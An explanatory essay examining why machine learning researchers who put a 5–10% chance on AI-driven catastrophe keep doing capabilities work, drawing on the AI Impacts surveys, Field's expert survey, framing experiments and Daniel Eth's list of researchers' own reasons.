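# Why machine learning researchers who see a risk of AI catastrophe keep building AI

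## The apparent contradiction and the explanations offered for it

Nearly all of today's artificial intelligence (AI) comes from machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. In surveys, the median machine learning researcher puts the chance that advanced AI leads to an *extinction-level outcome* at about 5 to 10%, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Few of these researchers work on lowering that chance, and many work on making AI more capable. Observers disagree about why, and some deny that there is anything odd to explain.

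Suppose a researcher at a *frontier company* (one that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI) puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10%. She works on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data, and she is now helping to build a model larger than any her company has trained before. A 10% chance of extinction amounts to about 800 million expected deaths. According to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Her estimate for AI is ten thousand times that limit.

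The researcher is invented, but Jacob Coxon held a job like hers at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before resigning in September 2026 with a warning that made the puzzle front-page news. That week, Thompson (2026) complained in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that most people who issue such warnings go back to work and build more powerful AI. The charge of contradiction is older. In May 2023 many leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) answered that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once.

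The charge against the pretraining researcher depends on four conditions. First, the 10% must be her *credence*, meaning how likely she really thinks the outcome is, and not only her *stated probability*, the figure she gives when asked (people in the field call it "p(doom)"). Second, her work must make the outcome more likely. Third, she must think the outcome is bad enough to outweigh the good her work does. Fourth, she must be able and willing to act on that judgement when doing so requires sacrifice. A *belief–behaviour gap*, a mismatch between what people say they believe and what they do, can appear when any of the four fails, but she is acting against her own view of the world only when the first three hold. Economists often infer what people want or believe from what they choose, a method they call *revealed preference*, but an observer cannot tell from her choice of job alone which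 condition has failed.

### What machine learning researchers do

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the research work of a frontier company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, including deciding what to study, writing code, monitoring training runs and reporting results. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), most of this work aims to improve the intelligence or performance of one of the company's core models. Researchers design the improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge successful ideas into the main training run.

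*Capabilities research* is work aimed mainly at making AI systems able to do more. Some kinds matter more to the risk than others. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours judges in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that scaling, which means using larger models, more data and more computing power, contributes most to the arrival of very powerful AI. Fine-tuning a finished model or building products on it contributes less, though good products attract the investment that pays for the next round of scaling.

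*Safety research* aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems beyond any reduction that comes from improving their capabilities. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides it into four areas. Robustness research helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations, and monitoring research helps people detect hazards such as hidden functions in a model. *Alignment* research, in the broad sense of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend, covers dishonesty and power-seeking. Systemic safety research addresses the setting in which a system operates, including the people who might misuse it.

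The condition about better capabilities in that definition matters because the two kinds of work overlap. Hendrycks and Mazeika compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and found that the more accurate ones also tended to be better at noticing anomalous inputs, which is a safety measure. So a researcher can raise the safety score just by building a better classifier. They call gains in general ability that accompany a safety result "capabilities externalities", and ask safety researchers to measure them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers that people prefer, is a well-known hard case because it makes models easier to control but has arguably sped up the whole field. According to *Safetywashing* (2024), research from safety teams or famous safety researchers often gets the safety label by default, so a researcher's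 job title doesn't settle which kind of work they are doing.

Much machine learning research is neither. An anonymous reader of a blog post by Daniel Eth gave the examples of a new programming language for Bayesian statistics and an abstruse proof about decision problems. Either could appear at the same conference as work on connecting a giant language model to machinery in the real world. The reader compared the term "AI researcher" to a hypothetical use of "energy researcher" to cover chemists, solar-panel developers and people who extract fossil fuels. Nobody would call the solar-panel developer a hypocrite for warning about climate change. Work on fairness, accountability and transparency is also hard to classify. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats these as problems of present-day systems that could become matters of survival if AI grows far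 more powerful. Official statistics are little help in sizing the groups because they do not neatly capture who builds AI, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out.

### Three gaps under one name

People who accuse AI researchers of inconsistency often have different researchers in mind.

The pretraining researcher says the risk of catastrophe is high, yet she does capabilities research. One might call this the *contribution gap*. If her risk estimate and her view of her own work are both sincere, she thinks she may be adding to the danger.

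The Bayesian programmer shows an *omission gap*. He also puts the chance of extinction at 10%, but his work doesn't make it more likely, and he is criticized only for not doing safety research. This is a contradiction only if we also assume that people should work on the most serious problem they can help with. Most people don't live by that assumption. Many dentists, for example, think nuclear war is a serious danger but continue to work as dentists.

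Safety researchers at frontier companies face a different complaint, that they work to reduce the risk while their employer builds the systems they fear. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, says he works there in the hope of making extinction-level outcomes less likely. 80,000 Hours finds the case for such jobs plausible, because staff get access to stronger models and more computing power than outsiders do, and because some roles can reduce risk even at a company that increases it overall. Critics dispute that this work reduces risk on balance, a view that doesn't require doubting the researchers' sincerity. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* warns that techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn them into products, and that research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. The essay *Several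 promising software engineers have asked me* argues that most safety work at these companies "enables or excuses" further scaling.

A survey of the whole field will mostly find omission gaps, because so much of the field does neither kind of work. Resignations and open letters from frontier companies are evidence about the other two kinds of gap, so evidence about one group can be badly misleading about another.

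### Five explanations

One possibility is that the numbers are *unreflective answers*, which people give when asked but which aren't their actual credences. According to Axios (2026), in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 10% can be shorthand inside a company for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. *Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests a deeper problem, that what people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they actually expect can diverge. But Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, thinks people in this circle have earned the right to be believed, because they described the same fears for two decades, including years when the subject was pure science fiction.

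*Diffusion of responsibility* is the tendency to feel less obliged to act when others could act too. The size of the field invites it. An adviser whom 80,000 Hours quotes anonymously counted around 6,000 authors at the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and reckoned that one more person adds 1/6,000 to the field. (The adviser was arguing that a safety-minded person could do capabilities work for a while, to learn, at little cost to the world.)

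Researchers may also believe that safety work would achieve nothing. *Tractability* is how much of a problem an extra unit of effort would solve, and someone who thinks it is near zero has little reason to switch to safety work. On The Public's Radio, an interviewee named Liu put his p(doom) at around 50% and explained his smile by saying that "there's nothing we can do about it".

Another explanation is that capabilities research at a frontier company offers high pay, prestige and absorbing problems. Part of the pay often comes as shares that *vest*, or become the employee's own, only after a set period. 80,000 Hours reports that these "golden handcuffs" lead some people to stay longer than they think they should.

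The last of the five is inevitability. Someone who reasons this way judges a job by its *counterfactual effect*, the difference between what happens if she does it and what would have happened otherwise. *Replaceability*, the degree to which someone else would do the same work, reduces that difference. Elon Musk said in 2025 that he had joined the race after years of hesitation because it was "happening whether I do it or not". A more ambitious version of the argument holds that participation does good. Marks attributes the companies' persistence partly to commercial incentives and partly to a belief that they are racing less responsible developers. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee (testimony on openparliament.ca) that company heads are scared of what they are about to build and would like something to defuse the race, but generally do not believe that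 anything can.

### Eth's seven reasons

Most of these five explanations come from observers. In *Given Extinction Worries, Why Don't AI Researchers Quit?*, Daniel Eth (2023) collected worried researchers' own reasons for continuing. He wrote it in June, a week after the extinction statement, because readers who saw only the contradiction were drifting towards conspiracy theories about the signatories' motives. He did not aim to defend or criticise the researchers.

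| Reason in Eth's list | How it answers the charge |
|---|---|
| Their specific research isn't risky | Denies that the work adds to the danger |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and likelier to go well if they take part | Denies that quitting would lower the risk |
| AGI is far enough off that it makes sense to keep working for now | Denies that the time to stop has come |
| Advancing AI lowers the total risk of global catastrophe, by reducing other risks | Denies that the work makes catastrophe likelier overall |
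| The benefits of AGI outweigh even the risk of extinction | Accepts the danger and calls the gamble worthwhile |
| AGI is worth it even if it does cause human extinction | Denies that extinction settles the matter |
| Commitment to science for science's sake | Gives a motive, and leaves the charge unanswered |

AGI here means, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Six of the seven reasons imply that there is no contradiction. Four of these rest on factual claims, and a researcher who accepts one of them can believe in a 10% risk, badly want to avoid it, and still see no conflict with her work. The other two rest on values, so the researcher may agree with her critics about every fact. The seventh reason, love of science, doesn't resolve the contradiction, because a person can be devoted to a line of research and also think it reckless.

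The list does not say how many researchers hold each view. In the comments, Eth agreed that the point about harmless research applies to most AI researchers. Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, claimed that a significant minority would welcome or accept extinction. When asked for a source, Miller pointed to examples in Eth's post and to people on Twitter. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asking whether it would be so bad if AI systems took over and killed everyone. A few quotations like this are weak evidence for Miller's claim.

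Eth's list omits three of the five explanations: money, the belief that somebody else will deal with the problem, and the admission that one's estimate of the risk was a guess. People rarely give these as their reasons, so interviews and open letters will tend to under-report them, even if all three are true.

### What each explanation predicts

Since researchers' own accounts are a partial guide, the explanations need tests that do not depend on candour.

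| Explanation | What should turn up if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreflective answers | Stated probabilities shift with the wording of the question and with an hour's thought, and fit poorly with the person's other opinions | Numbers stay put under different questions, and people with higher numbers make different choices |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Researchers say that safety work is needed and could succeed, but that others should do it; a personal request, or a position of unusual influence, changes what they do | People with great individual influence act no differently from people with little |
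| Intractability | Researchers say that extra effort would not help, and they move to safety research once it offers concrete problems and visible progress | Researchers call the problem solvable and still stay away |
| Incentives | Choices follow pay, status and job security; departures bunch after vesting dates; comparable offers in safety research draw people across | Equal pay and standing move almost nobody |
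| Inevitability | Researchers would accept a halt that bound everyone while refusing to stop alone, and they care which company gets ahead | Researchers oppose a halt even when all their rivals would have to stop |

Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, provides evidence of the first sort, but it is hard to interpret. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both. Those respondents may have been careless, or they may equally have 	concluded that catastrophe could come from AI well short of AGI. Field also found that 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that advanced AI systems with very different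 goals would tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation, and it is central to the usual argument for extinction risk. Someone could still arrive at a 10% estimate through a different argument.

The explanations also differ in which gaps they can account for. Despair about safety research could explain an omission gap, but it gives the pretraining researcher no reason to train a larger model. Inevitability could excuse her work on the model, but it does little to explain why the Bayesian programmer ignores safety. Incentives and diffusion of responsibility could produce any of the three gaps. Unreflective answers could produce a contribution gap or an omission gap, but they don't explain the employer gap well, because safety researchers have built careers on their worry about AI risk.

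Several of these explanations can apply to the same person. *Making Sense of the Death Race* imagines an engineer who expects everyone to die, thinks her own effect on the odds is tiny, and enjoys the salary in the meantime. Incentives can also affect beliefs, by making a low estimate of the risk more comfortable to hold. Pay would then lower researchers' stated probability of catastrophe as well as their willingness to quit, and a survey would show only a small gap between belief and behavior where the incentive was strongest.

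## What researchers say in surveys

The figure of 5 to 10% comes from surveys that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The group ran another survey in 2024, but the 2023 answers are still the newest in print. Katja Grace, who leads the series, wrote in October 2025 in the group's *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the 2024 results were "coming soon". In March 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) still used the 2023 answers as its benchmark for the field.

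### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2022 it invited a random half of the previous year's authors, and 738 took part. For 2023 the group added four more venues and wrote to every author it could find. It reached 18,459 working addresses and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

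Nearly all respondents got a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such machines will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023, the median probability given to the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%.

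Later in the survey, each person got one of three direct questions about extinction. The basic question was how likely "future AI advances" were to wipe out humanity or disempower it about as severely and permanently. The second version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added "within the next 100 years" to the basic question.

| Outcome | Median 2016 | Median 2022 | Median 2023 | Mean 2023 |
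|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad", given high-level machine intelligence | 5% | 5% | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | not asked | 5% | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | not asked | 10% | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% | 14.4% |

The second version of the question, which asked about losing control of AI, drew the highest estimates. This is odd, because loss of control is only one way AI advances could end in disaster.

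The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. On the five-outcome question, one in ten gave at least 25%.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of those optimists still gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Of the respondents asked about people's concerns over future AI risks, about 55% said these concerns come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. The typical respondent puts the chance of disaster at 5%, half the pretraining researcher's estimate of 10%, though plenty of respondents would agree with her.

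The medians also did not change, even though respondents came to expect the technology much sooner. In 2022, respondents as a group gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2060; in 2023, that date was 2047. Meanwhile, the mean probability they gave to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. An earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare, so one might have expected these estimates to rise.

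It isn't clear which catastrophes respondents had in mind. AI Impacts deliberately asked about more than literal extinction, which it concedes may account for only a small part of the total. Some respondents wrote in other risks when they had the chance. Reporting the result as "researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" therefore simplifies it.

Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of AI experts about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert puts the chance of this by 2100 at 2%. If by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, the median estimate is 10%. This definition includes disasters that most of humanity survives and excludes a loss of control in which few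 people die, so the results don't show whether researchers' estimates of an extinction-level outcome have gone up or down since 2023.

### Who did not answer

Because 85% of the invited researchers did not take part, the results could be skewed if people who fear AI were keener to respond. To limit this, AI Impacts described the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress. It also offered everyone $50, after a pilot in which people offered the money responded at a much higher rate than people offered nothing. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit when extinction came up. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction first appears on the third.

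AI Impacts also compared those who replied with those who didn't. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate, and their median answer on the extinction questions was 10%, against 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe. These two gaps bias the results in different directions. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part, but AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) shows that 59% of them gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, close to the 58% of all respondents who did. Among people with at least twenty years in their field, the share was 48%.

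The best evidence against a large bias comes from respondents with little interest in the subject. AI Impacts asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median on the extinction questions was again 5%, compared with 9% among those who answered "a lot" or "a great deal". The first group is unlikely to have filled in a long questionnaire out of fear of AI. However, 5% may also be what people say when they have no considered view.

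Some researchers declined to take the survey because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who had refused the survey to give their reasons. Only twelve did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

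A fairly modest bias in who replied would be enough to move the median. If 48% of non-respondents would have given the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of respondents, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%. It probably wouldn't be far below, and a median of 3% would leave much the same puzzle. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives an example of strong self-selection. Its respondents had chosen to attend a Harvard University event about existential risk from AI. Before the event began, their median answer to a question adapted from AI Impacts was in the range from 40 to 60%.

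### What researchers want done

A probability of disaster says little about what a person thinks anyone should do. A few of the 2023 questions come closer to behaviour.

AI Impacts asked researchers whether society should prioritize AI safety research more or less than it does now. Seventy percent answered "more" or "much more," and 8% wanted less. The survey defined safety research much as the field does.

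Two things make it hard to conclude from this that researchers aren't doing what they recommend. First, the question was about society, and a person can want society to have more nurses without feeling obliged to become one. That attitude could come from diffusion of responsibility, or from a sensible division of labour if the respondent is good at Bayesian statistics but not at safety work. Second, some of the 70% may have wanted more work on risks other than extinction, such as deepfakes. When AI Impacts asked about eleven worrying scenarios, 86% said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 71% said the same about AI worsening economic inequality.

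The three questions about alignment are more specific. Before answering them, respondents read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that a highly capable system will pursue exactly the objective it has, even if that objective leaves out things people care about.

| Question about the problem | Answers in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Is it important? | 54% said "very important" or "among the most important problems in the field" |
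| How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI? | 57% said harder or much harder |
| How valuable is it to work on today, compared with other problems in AI? | 31% said more valuable, 39% as valuable, 30% less valuable |

The last row explains much of the omission gap. The 69% of respondents who think alignment is no more valuable to work on than their current problem have no reason, in their own view, to change fields. The puzzle remains for those in the other 31% who don't already work on alignment.

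Of the respondents, 54% put the problem in the top two categories of importance, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today. At least 23% therefore rated the problem as important without thinking it more valuable to work on, which raises the question of why a very important problem would not be an especially valuable one to work on.

Timing may be part of the explanation, because the question was about the value of working on alignment "today" and respondents as a group saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence only by 2047. If so, the answers could look different now. The difficulty of the problem may be another reason, which would support the explanation that researchers think safety work is intractable. But 70% rated alignment as at least as valuable to work on as other problems, which suggests that most don't think the effort is futile. Difficulty alone may not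 deter them, since many researchers like hard problems.

Opinions about how fast AI should progress bear more directly on capabilities research. AI Impacts asked respondents which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. It told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

| Preferred speed | Share of respondents in 2023 |
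|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

About 35% wanted slower progress and 38% wanted it faster. The instruction about all projects matters because it removes the reason companies most often give for continuing, which is that stopping alone would hand the lead to a rival. Even without that concern, nearly two-thirds did not prefer a slowdown. Those researchers don't need inevitability as an excuse for doing capabilities research, because they want faster progress or at least don't want it slower.

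Some researchers who don't want AI progress to slow down must also see a serious risk. If 58% of researchers give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance and 65% prefer the current speed or a faster one, then at least 23% do both, allowing for sampling error, since only 675 people answered the question about speed. These researchers may think that speed makes little difference to the risk. Or they may think the benefits are worth the risk, since respondents on average gave extremely good outcomes a 23% chance and extremely bad ones 9%. In that case the third condition of the charge fails, because they do not think the danger outweighs the good. By the same arithmetic, at least 35% wanted more safety research but not slower progress.

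The contribution gap is sharper among the 35% who wanted progress to slow down. Any of them who work on making models more capable are contributing to the progress they told AI Impacts they wanted slowed. Their individual effect may be tiny, and some of them do work unrelated to frontier AI. Still, the survey shows that a large minority of the field would have felt better about humanity's future if everyone, themselves included, had slowed down.

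That minority may have become a majority. Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This figure is not directly comparable with the 35% from AI Impacts, which asked about global AI progress as a whole, because a person can want the most advanced projects to slow down and the rest of AI to speed up. Still, there is some reason to think opinion has moved in this direction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, both optimists and pessimists argued that faster progress raises the risk because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. Only the 2023 answers are available on the priority of safety and the value of alignment work.

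### Safety researchers, academics and engineers

A median for the whole field can hide a simple pattern in which worried people go into safety research and unworried people do everything else. Field is one of the few to have compared the groups. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of NeurIPS papers, and about 10% answered. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for six of them:

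| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
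| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Views seem to vary by occupation, with the main divide between safety researchers and everyone else. Academics and people in industry give similar answers on almost every item. All three groups agree that technical researchers should be concerned and disagree that safety work is a waste of time. The average engineer in the sample leans towards thinking the risks are overstated, but also thinks colleagues should worry about them.

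The safety column deserves very little weight. Safety researchers made up 9% of those who gave an occupation, and every average in their column is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests it rests on about seven people. Most of them came from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, an AI safety research programme in which Field was taking part. A few different fellows could have changed the averages a lot. The gap on "overstated" is wide enough that it probably reflects a real difference, but the exact averages are unreliable.

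If the difference is real, it could have several causes. People who fear catastrophe may choose safety jobs. Or safety work may cause the fear, by exposing researchers to arguments that others never meet. In Field's sample, 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Both groups may also believe what suits them, since a safety researcher's career depends on the danger being real and an engineer may feel more comfortable if it isn't.

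Field ran a small experiment that bears on the second possibility. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article that mentions neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the data were too weak to show that the reading had caused it. Reading an argument for a few minutes evidently doesn't give an engineer the views of a safety researcher, but years in the job might, so the experiment only slightly favours selection.

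The larger AI Impacts sample is more useful for understanding motivation. If company salaries led people to play down the danger, respondents in industry should give lower estimates than academics, but the median on the extinction questions was 5% in both groups. This is only weak evidence against that idea, because "industry" includes many people whose work is far removed from frontier companies, and a median can miss differences between groups when so many people answer in round numbers.

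Researchers in Field's data were consistent to the extent that those who wanted to press ahead with AI also tended to see less to fear. People who thought we should build AGI soon tended to agree that we can always switch off a misbehaving system, with an average score of 3.4, while those who thought we should never build it averaged 1.8. Sorting of this kind could considerably shrink the gap between belief and behaviour, but it would have to be very thorough to close it. Safety research would have needed to employ more than a third of the field to include everyone who gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance in 2023.

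## Whether the survey numbers are considered beliefs

A researcher who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 5% in a survey may have thought about the question for only a few seconds. If that figure doesn't reflect what she believes, her work on AI may not conflict with her beliefs.

People who doubt the figures tend to conflate three claims. The first is that the numbers are *noise*, so the same researcher might answer 1% or 20% next week. The second is that they are *inflated*, meaning that she has a steady opinion, such as "very unlikely", but writes down a far larger number than she would accept on reflection. The third is that they are *inert*, meaning that she does believe the 5% she reports, but the belief has no connection to her decisions. Similarly, many people in earthquake zones know the odds of a major earthquake but have never bolted their bookcases to the wall. The gap between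 belief and behaviour is real if the beliefs are inert, but could be partly an illusion if the numbers are noise or inflated.

### One question, two dates

AI Impacts included an experiment on framing in its 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents, chosen at random, how likely high-level machine intelligence was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. They asked the other half how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The two forms of the question are logically equivalent, so someone who thinks the chance will reach 50% in 17 years should answer "50%" when asked how likely it is within 17 years.

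Respondents who gave dates put the even chance 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The earlier surveys showed the same pattern, and Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate. Asking about automating all occupations instead of all tasks had a larger effect, moving the even-odds date from 2047 to 2116. The two questions aren't quite equivalent, because people thought about truck drivers, surgeons and other particular jobs before answering the one about occupations. Still, it is hard to see why machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people would need another seventy years to do every job.

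Most researchers evidently work out a date only when asked, and the form of the question affects their answer. Some also answer carelessly. Of the 2,778 respondents, 196 gave probabilities that fell over time, though an event can't become less likely to have happened by a later date. The answers still carry information. Even the 34-year figure was shorter than the 37 years that the two forms together produced in 2022, so a year of rapid progress shortened the forecasts enough to be visible despite the effect of the question's form.

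The extinction questions show a milder effect, with a median of 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general. Psychologists call this kind of error the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story feels more probable than the general outcome that includes it. The doubling exaggerates the difference, since the means were only about three points apart. Many people answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

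If framing can change an extinction estimate by a factor of two, or even five, then 5% might really be 1%. That is still 80 million expected deaths, so errors of this size don't explain why researchers who give such estimates keep building AI.

### Percentages and odds

A much larger effect appeared among the general public. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament on threats to humanity that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Specialists debated the risks for four months with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. For comparison, the institute put similar questions to 912 college graduates. Their median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance of extinction from AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters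 and the specialists.

The institute then asked members of the same group again in a different way. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Then it asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

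The AI estimate had dropped by a factor of 600,000. In a world of 8 billion people, that reduces the expected deaths from 160 million to about 270. If researchers' estimates fell as far, there would be almost no need to explain why they keep building AI.

Neither the low figure nor the percentage figure is a reliable measure of what people believe. In *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up in which the institute removed the rarest events from the list. Several people then chose the lowest number that remained. They may have wanted to say "very unlikely" and picked the answer that meant this on the scale they were given, which is 1 or 2 on a percentage scale and one in many millions on a list that runs into the millions.

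The experiment changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which change mattered. Readers argued about this in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One suspected that the examples of rare events had lowered the answers. Another thought the switch from percentages to odds could lower them by itself, because people see odds in lotteries and percentages in elections.

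The most important open question about the surveys is whether AI researchers would react like the public. Karger said in September 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the experiment on specialists or superforecasters. Grace and colleagues concede that a similar effect might influence their respondents, but expect quantitative training to reduce it. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, so further reflection seems unlikely to produce much lower ones. But people who already worry about AI also have more reason to think about it, which weakens that argument. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that experts could be far less susceptible than the public and still be badly wrong. If the format changed researchers' answers by a factor of only ten thousand, 5% would become 1 in 200,000.

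### Why people write 5% or 10%

People answering in percentages can choose from about a hundred whole numbers, but most use only a few. Anything below 1% needs a decimal point. For such small chances, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests expected frequencies, such as "1 in 1,000 people". It also reports that people generally find "5%" less alarming than "1 in 20", so a researcher can write 5% without feeling that she has said anything dramatic.

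Joshua Blake, commenting under Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, guessed that many respondents put 5% to mean "small chance, don't know", so he treats the median as an upper limit on what researchers believe. Karger's favourite example is Lina Khan, who is from outside the field. When she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, Khan told a *New York Times* podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI and extinction, and then put the chance at about 15%.

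The five-outcome question about high-level machine intelligence may push answers up, because a person with no idea might give each outcome some probability. Of the respondents, 64% did give both extremes a probability above zero.

Practice would help people estimate the chance of human extinction, but they have no way to practice. Weather forecasters learn what a 5% chance of rain means by seeing how often it rains after they forecast one. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid strike from past impacts. Human extinction has no track record, so a person who misjudges its probability gets no correction.

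Researchers' reluctance to go below 1% may also be partly good judgement. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a very low estimate is only as good as the argument behind it. Suppose a researcher has an argument that puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a mistake. If it does, she would put the risk at 5%. Her overall estimate should then be about 1 in 2,000, nearly all of it from the possibility that she is wrong. To reach 1 in 30 million, she would need to be almost certain of her reasoning, which is hard to justify for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

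### The critics' case

Some people whom AI Impacts invited to take its survey have criticized it. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. Van Erven told Scientific American that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen or what the AI could do. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part, objected that some questions required respondents to assume that machines better than humans at every task will exist. Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully, and notes that nobody asked them to back up their predictions.

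The complaint about assumptions explains little of the result. Respondents were told to assume such machines only in the five-box question, and the median answers to the direct questions about extinction were as high or higher. Van Erven's complaint is harder to dismiss, because one respondent may have imagined a rogue superintelligence and another an engineered virus, and their figures don't measure the same thing. But it isn't clear that vagueness makes the answers too high, since estimates were highest for the one version of the question that gave even a rough mechanism, loss of human control.

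Other critics suspect that an agenda shaped the survey. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity's survival. Grace told Scientific American that this criticism is hard to prevent, and pointed to her essay setting out arguments against AI extinction risk. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose authors might have answered differently.

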